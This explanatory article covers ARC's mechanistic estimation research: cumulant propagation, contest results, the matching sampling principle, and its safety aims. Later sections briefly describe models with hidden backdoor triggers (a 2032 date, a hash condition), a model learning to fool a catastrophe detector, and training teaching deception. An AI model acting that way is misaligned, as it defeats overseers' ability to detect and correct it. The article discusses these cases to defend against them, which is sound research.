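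The factor of n is the gain in the least favourable case. Suppose the target is a squared error slightly below 1/n², just too small for K = 2. Sampling needs about n² runs, or n⁴ operations. With K = 3, the basic version also takes n⁴ and the factorised version n³. If the target is 1/n³, sampling takes n⁵ operations, while the K = 3 algorithms take the same number as before. These estimates omit constants that depend on K and depth, so the theorems alone do not establish whether the method is useful at any particular width.

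### Accuracy in experiments

Wu and colleagues ran the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and averaged the error over all outputs and five random seeds. They estimated the true means from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples per network. They divided every squared error by the variance of a single run, so that the error of sampling with N runs is exactly 1/N. They measured computation in floating-point operations.

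With one hidden layer, the estimates are exact because the inputs to the only ReLU step are exactly Gaussian. At width 256, the factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. The advantage with 4 layers held over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8 hidden layers, the factorised algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The error closely followed the predicted 1/n^K at large widths, and networks with GELU and tanh activations behaved similarly.

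Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, a stronger competitor than ordinary sampling, replaces the random inputs with ones that cover the space more evenly. In the same tests, it improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, far less than cumulant propagation did on the shallower networks. Because it still works by running the network, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) do not class it as mechanistic in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, though they define that term only informally.

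The gains in operation counts do not yet carry over to running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware. The code also repeats many calculations, since a third cumulant is the same whatever the order of its three neurons, and Wu and colleagues leave these repeats out of their counts. They expect better code to close the gap, since nearly all the counted operations are matrix multiplications or similar products, which computers handle efficiently.

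### Deep and narrow networks

Each ReLU step pushes the distribution a little further from Gaussian, and the effects build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output variance, is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K. They base this on a heuristic analysis and have no proof. In their experiments at width 256, the error grew roughly as L^K once the network was deep enough.

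Under this rule, doubling the depth doubles the error for K = 1 but multiplies it by 16 for K = 4, which is consistent with cumulant propagation doing worse than sampling at 8 layers. The relative error of sampling does not grow with depth. The number of operations sampling needs grows in proportion to the depth, while the number the factorised algorithm needs grows with the square of the depth. In deep enough networks, the factorised algorithm takes more operations than the basic one.

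Cumulant propagation fails on narrow networks for the same reason, since a small n also makes L/n large. The extra power of L/n from raising K then reduces the error only slightly, and the constant in front may grow faster than the power shrinks. In the experiments, higher orders sometimes made the estimates worse at small widths. Sampling doesn't have this limit, because more runs reduce its expected error at any width.

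No known mechanistic estimator matches sampling as the depth goes to infinity, or as the tolerance goes to zero at a fixed width. The Alignment Research Center also lists the case where depth grows in proportion to width as an open problem. Wu and colleagues believe that a sample-free algorithm exists whose error does not increase with depth, but they have not found one.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

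In 2026, ARC ran a public contest to find better algorithms with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers say that their methods "break down as the depth grows" and that they are very confident others can improve on them. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, although the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

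The task was essentially the one in the paper. Entrants submitted programs that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated its neurons' average values. AIcrowd explains that the score was the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used. This fraction had a minimum so that inaccurate programs could not win by using very little compute. The final ranking was to be based on networks that no entrant had seen.

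| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The 32-layer round offered $50,000 in prizes (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), and Phase 2 offered another $100,000.

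According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", and the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. If the error scales as (L/n)^K, as conjectured, cutting the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64 reduces the error for K = 3 by a factor of 512.

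In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the entrant jamesrahenry (2026) describes several strong entries that ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 inputs in evenly spread directions, arranged in opposite pairs. The inputs only need to cover the directions, because doubling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output. These entries also used the weights to save computation, for instance by skipping neurons that almost never became active.

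One group, Team Puffi, entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the team's program built on the ARC algorithm, where lower is better. According to jamesrahenry, their sampling program scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better. The sampling program also corrected its sampled averages with a cumulant-based estimate of the ninth layer, which cut the error by 17.6 per cent. The team measured how the ARC algorithm's error grew with depth and found exponents of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, close to the 3 and 4 that the conjecture predicts.

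The evidence on methods in Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, comes from entrants rather than from a final ranking. In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo described a factorised K = 3 program that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September. 504aldo reported a score of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 200 times better than the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling on the same networks.

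The published algorithm could not have achieved this without changes, because with K = 3 it would have used 3.7 times the allowed budget. 504aldo reduced the computation by combining matrix products and compressing the contributions of earlier layers. 504aldo then roughly halved the squared error by adding a crude estimate of some fourth cumulants, obtained by multiplying covariances by one fitted number per layer. The programs at the top of the leaderboard used less computation and were more accurate, and 504aldo did not know how they worked.

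## The intended use: explaining and predicting trained networks

ARC aims to predict how trained networks behave, including on inputs nobody has tried. The algorithms for wide random networks need only the weights, because independent random weights contain no pattern for an argument π to describe. Training puts patterns into the weights, and ARC expects an estimator to need an explanation of those patterns.

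### Explanations written for an algorithm

An explanation in this sense is a formal object that an estimator takes as input. A simple example is the list of cumulants to track in a circuit. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Most interpretability research looks for a partial account of a network that a person can understand, whereas ARC wants a complete account from which an algorithm can deduce the network's behaviour.

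ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) scores an explanation by adding the number of bits needed to state it and the number of bits of surprise that remain. Its example is a circuit with eight input bits that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, there are 256 bits of surprise. Explaining that the bottom half of the circuit negates the top half, and that an OR gate joins them, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

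ARC also distinguishes deductive estimates from inductive ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple argument such as mean propagation gives an average output of 0, and nothing else is known about the network's structure. We run the network on 100 inputs and it outputs 1 every time. An inductive estimator based on sampling returns 1, on the assumption that the other inputs behave like these. A deductive estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it includes the 100 observed outputs and leaves all the others at their default of 0. With n = 100, the deductive estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

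If the network outputs 1 on every input, the deductive estimate is very inaccurate. ARC believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation. ARC requires the explanation because a model can behave well on every input its developers try and badly on others. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one ARC researcher, applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a deductive estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. It may still check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

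### Rare failures, anomalies and training

Suppose a detector C reads the output of a model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of a catastrophe is then the average of C(M(x)) over some distribution of inputs x, which is the average output of the larger network formed by M and C.

Knowing the structure of this network can greatly reduce the sampling needed. In ARC's example, C returns 1 only if three conditions hold, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each holds with probability one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

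Such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs convince it that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to forge convincing documents from 2032, and a capable model might notice the inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they could randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, and estimate how often the model would behave badly without having to find a forgery that worked.

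All this relies on the detector, which a capable model might learn to fool. ARC's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means noticing when a model gives its usual answer for a new reason. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The cameras normally show a diamond because there is one, but after someone tampers with them, they show the same picture because of the tampering. The plan is to explain why C usually returns 0 on the training inputs, and then to flag any input on which C returns 0 for a different reason. If A(x) = 1 marks a flagged input, developers would train the model to reduce the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so that fooling the detector would be penalized as much as setting it off. The ARC overview says that this idea has not yet been made into a well-defined conjecture and is mostly set aside for now.

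Developers could also train on the estimate itself. The estimates are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can lower an estimated loss directly. Wu and colleagues call this *mechanistic training*. Ordinary training averages the loss over sampled inputs. If a disaster has probability 10⁻⁹ and a loss of 10⁹, it adds 1 to the true average loss, but a training run with a million samples has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. An accurate estimate would include the disaster from the start. The Alignment Research Center expects the resulting models to generalise very differently, possibly giving up some performance elsewhere to avoid the rare event.

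### Evidence on rare events and training

The best evidence for rare-event estimation comes from random networks. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding the threshold. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3 on 205 random seeds and grouped the results by the size of the true probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as sampling with N = 5,695 runs.

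When a probability is 100 times smaller than 1/N, the typical error of sampling is ten times the probability, so always guessing 0 would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation had an error of under 30 per cent at that level, and it still outperformed all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

It can do this because a few statistics describe the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution well. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, it exceeds 3 about three times in ten million, and we can calculate this without seeing it happen. A hidden trigger in a trained model might not lie in the tail of such a regular distribution, so we can't conclude much about Hilton's example from this result.

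To test mechanistic training, Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They compared gradient descent on the estimated loss with ordinary training that used similar computation per step. The mechanistic version worked but was slightly less efficient. They suggest this may be because their error guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation does worst on narrow networks.

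In 2022, Fischer and colleagues provided earlier evidence that training on such estimates is possible. They trained small models in settings such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and described each class of images by its cumulants.

Sampling did better at estimating the probabilities of rare events in trained language models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with one to four layers. They chose each input token independently at random, and the rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as its top output. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use roughly 100,000 runs.

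Their best method based on the model's internals split each sample's final activations into two parts. It then recombined parts from different samples as if they were independent, which gave n² combinations from n samples. Sorting kept the running time close to linear in n. But Hilton reports that importance sampling did better. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Ordinary sampling and a simple Gaussian fit did worst. The tails of the real distribution did not match a Gaussian fitted to its bulk, which is a bad sign for any method that starts from Gaussian approximations. Hilton's team then turned to random networks, where it could prove results.

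People have worked out a useful heuristic explanation of one trained model. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model that approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. This shows that a useful explanation of a trained network can exist, but not that an algorithm can find one.

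### Why trained networks break the method

Cumulant propagation can drop high-order cumulants in wide random networks because the terms in each have random signs and largely cancel. Training can align the signs for particular neurons, which raises a third cumulant from about 1/n to 1/√n and a fourth from n^(−3/2) to 1/n. In a layer of width 256, an aligned fourth cumulant is about 1/256, which is as large as an ordinary third cumulant, but the K = 3 algorithm would still drop it.

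ARC's test case is a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random. The second-layer weights are trained, and they combine the hidden neurons into a single number, which then goes through a final activation function. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because with the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

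ARC's alternative is to approximate the combined number by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs. An infinite series then gives the cumulants of that number in terms of the polynomial's coefficients. The explanation π would supply the coefficients, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside ordinary training. The remaining problem is to sum the series. As of 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and had made partial progress on less extreme cases.

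Tracking more cumulants within each layer may not be enough, because a network can repeat a computation in different layers. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example with a function h that looks random and equals 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that keeps only a simple summary of the first layer does not capture how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two values as independent and estimates that the network outputs 1 only half the time. To get the right answer, it has to account for both layers computing the same function.

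The Alignment Research Center compares its programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each gradient step, for instance by identifying which high-order cumulants have become important. Alternatively, the explanation could describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

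Neither idea has yet produced a working method. The 2026 ARC overview says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use this kind of structure, and that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that suitable explanations always exist. Under the first form of its *matching sampling principle*, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting θ of the network's weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. Given π and a tolerance ε, the estimator should take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network would take, and its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. Sampling achieves the same accuracy in the same time.

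This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must now estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and π may not depend on c:

E_c[(estimate for c − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to contain all the answers. The results on random networks fit this form if c is the set of weights. There are then no trained parameters to explain, so π is empty.

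The argument for the principle is that any large deviation from a default estimate must have a cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and an average output of 0.49, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because different gates share inputs, π can describe the correlation. Or perhaps only 10 of the input bits affect the output, and by chance 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Then π can list those 10 bits, and the estimator can check every combination. If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it does only slightly better than sampling, so in general ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure.

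An explanation π is useful only if it can be found, so ARC proposes a second algorithm that follows the training process and builds π along the way, in time proportional to the training time. If this took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

One reason to watch training is that the finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. Another reason is that the right estimate can depend on how training chose the weights. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with m clauses, each containing three different variables. For a randomly chosen formula, (7/8)^m is a sensible estimate of the probability of catastrophic behavior. If training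 selected a formula unusually easy to satisfy, this estimate could be far too low. ARC argues that the information needed to correct the estimate was available during training, so an explaining algorithm with similar computing resources could record that information.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just become ARC's executive director again, writes that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations. But he puts the odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

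### Objections and replies

True arguments can mislead a heuristic estimator if they are chosen selectively. In ARC's toy problem of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120, the default estimate is 90 and the true sum is 78. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more. Someone who computes all the digits but reveals only these nine will raise the estimate to 109.5, although every argument is correct. A proof cannot mislead in this way, because leaving out other facts does not make its conclusion false.

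ARC proposes to let the explaining algorithm choose the arguments, and to judge the estimates by their average error over many training runs and contexts. An algorithm that consistently chose misleading arguments would fail this test. But the estimator does not have to verify π. ARC gives the example of a training process that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can report this but has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to accept the report without proof. Protection against misleading arguments therefore depends on a good explaining algorithm, which ARC has not yet built.

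Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the inputs that a deployed model receives. One option is to put a generative model in front of the network to turn random noise into inputs, such as pictures of animals for a classifier. But the generator is also a trained network, so it needs explaining too.

The 2026 ARC overview accepts that some facts, such as how often people ask for help with homework, can only be learned from data. It proposes using samples to learn about the inputs but analysing the model deductively. Training has optimised the model to look good to people and may have taught it to deceive them, whereas nothing comparable has shaped the data, unless someone has poisoned it.

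This can also reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose we have T samples from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 1, and we want to estimate the average of x² over the distribution. Averaging x² over the samples gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Estimating the mean first and calculating the average of x² from it reduces this to about 4/T. The improvement depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, and ARC has spent very little time on more realistic cases. Even a perfect estimate for one distribution can fail to detect a model whose behavior changes only on an input its testers could not have produced.

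Another possibility is that the gains come from using a network's structure, whether or not the method uses samples. Importance sampling, which performed best in the tests on small transformers, uses this structure, and so did some of the strongest sampling programs in ARC's contest.

The matching sampling principle implies that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as any unbiased sampling method, however sophisticated, in about the same time. Such a method is a program that turns random bits into an estimate. If we treat that program as the network M, its average output is the quantity we want and its variance is the method's squared error, so the result follows from the principle with ε = 1. The principle is a conjecture, which Wu and colleagues call bold. If it is true, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

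A stronger reason to avoid samples is that some triggers are practically impossible to find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with 100 zeros. Importance sampling cannot work gradually towards such an input. A deductive estimator could estimate the probability of misbehaviour as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by the same reasoning as for SHA-256, but it would first have to recognise the hash check in the trained weights.
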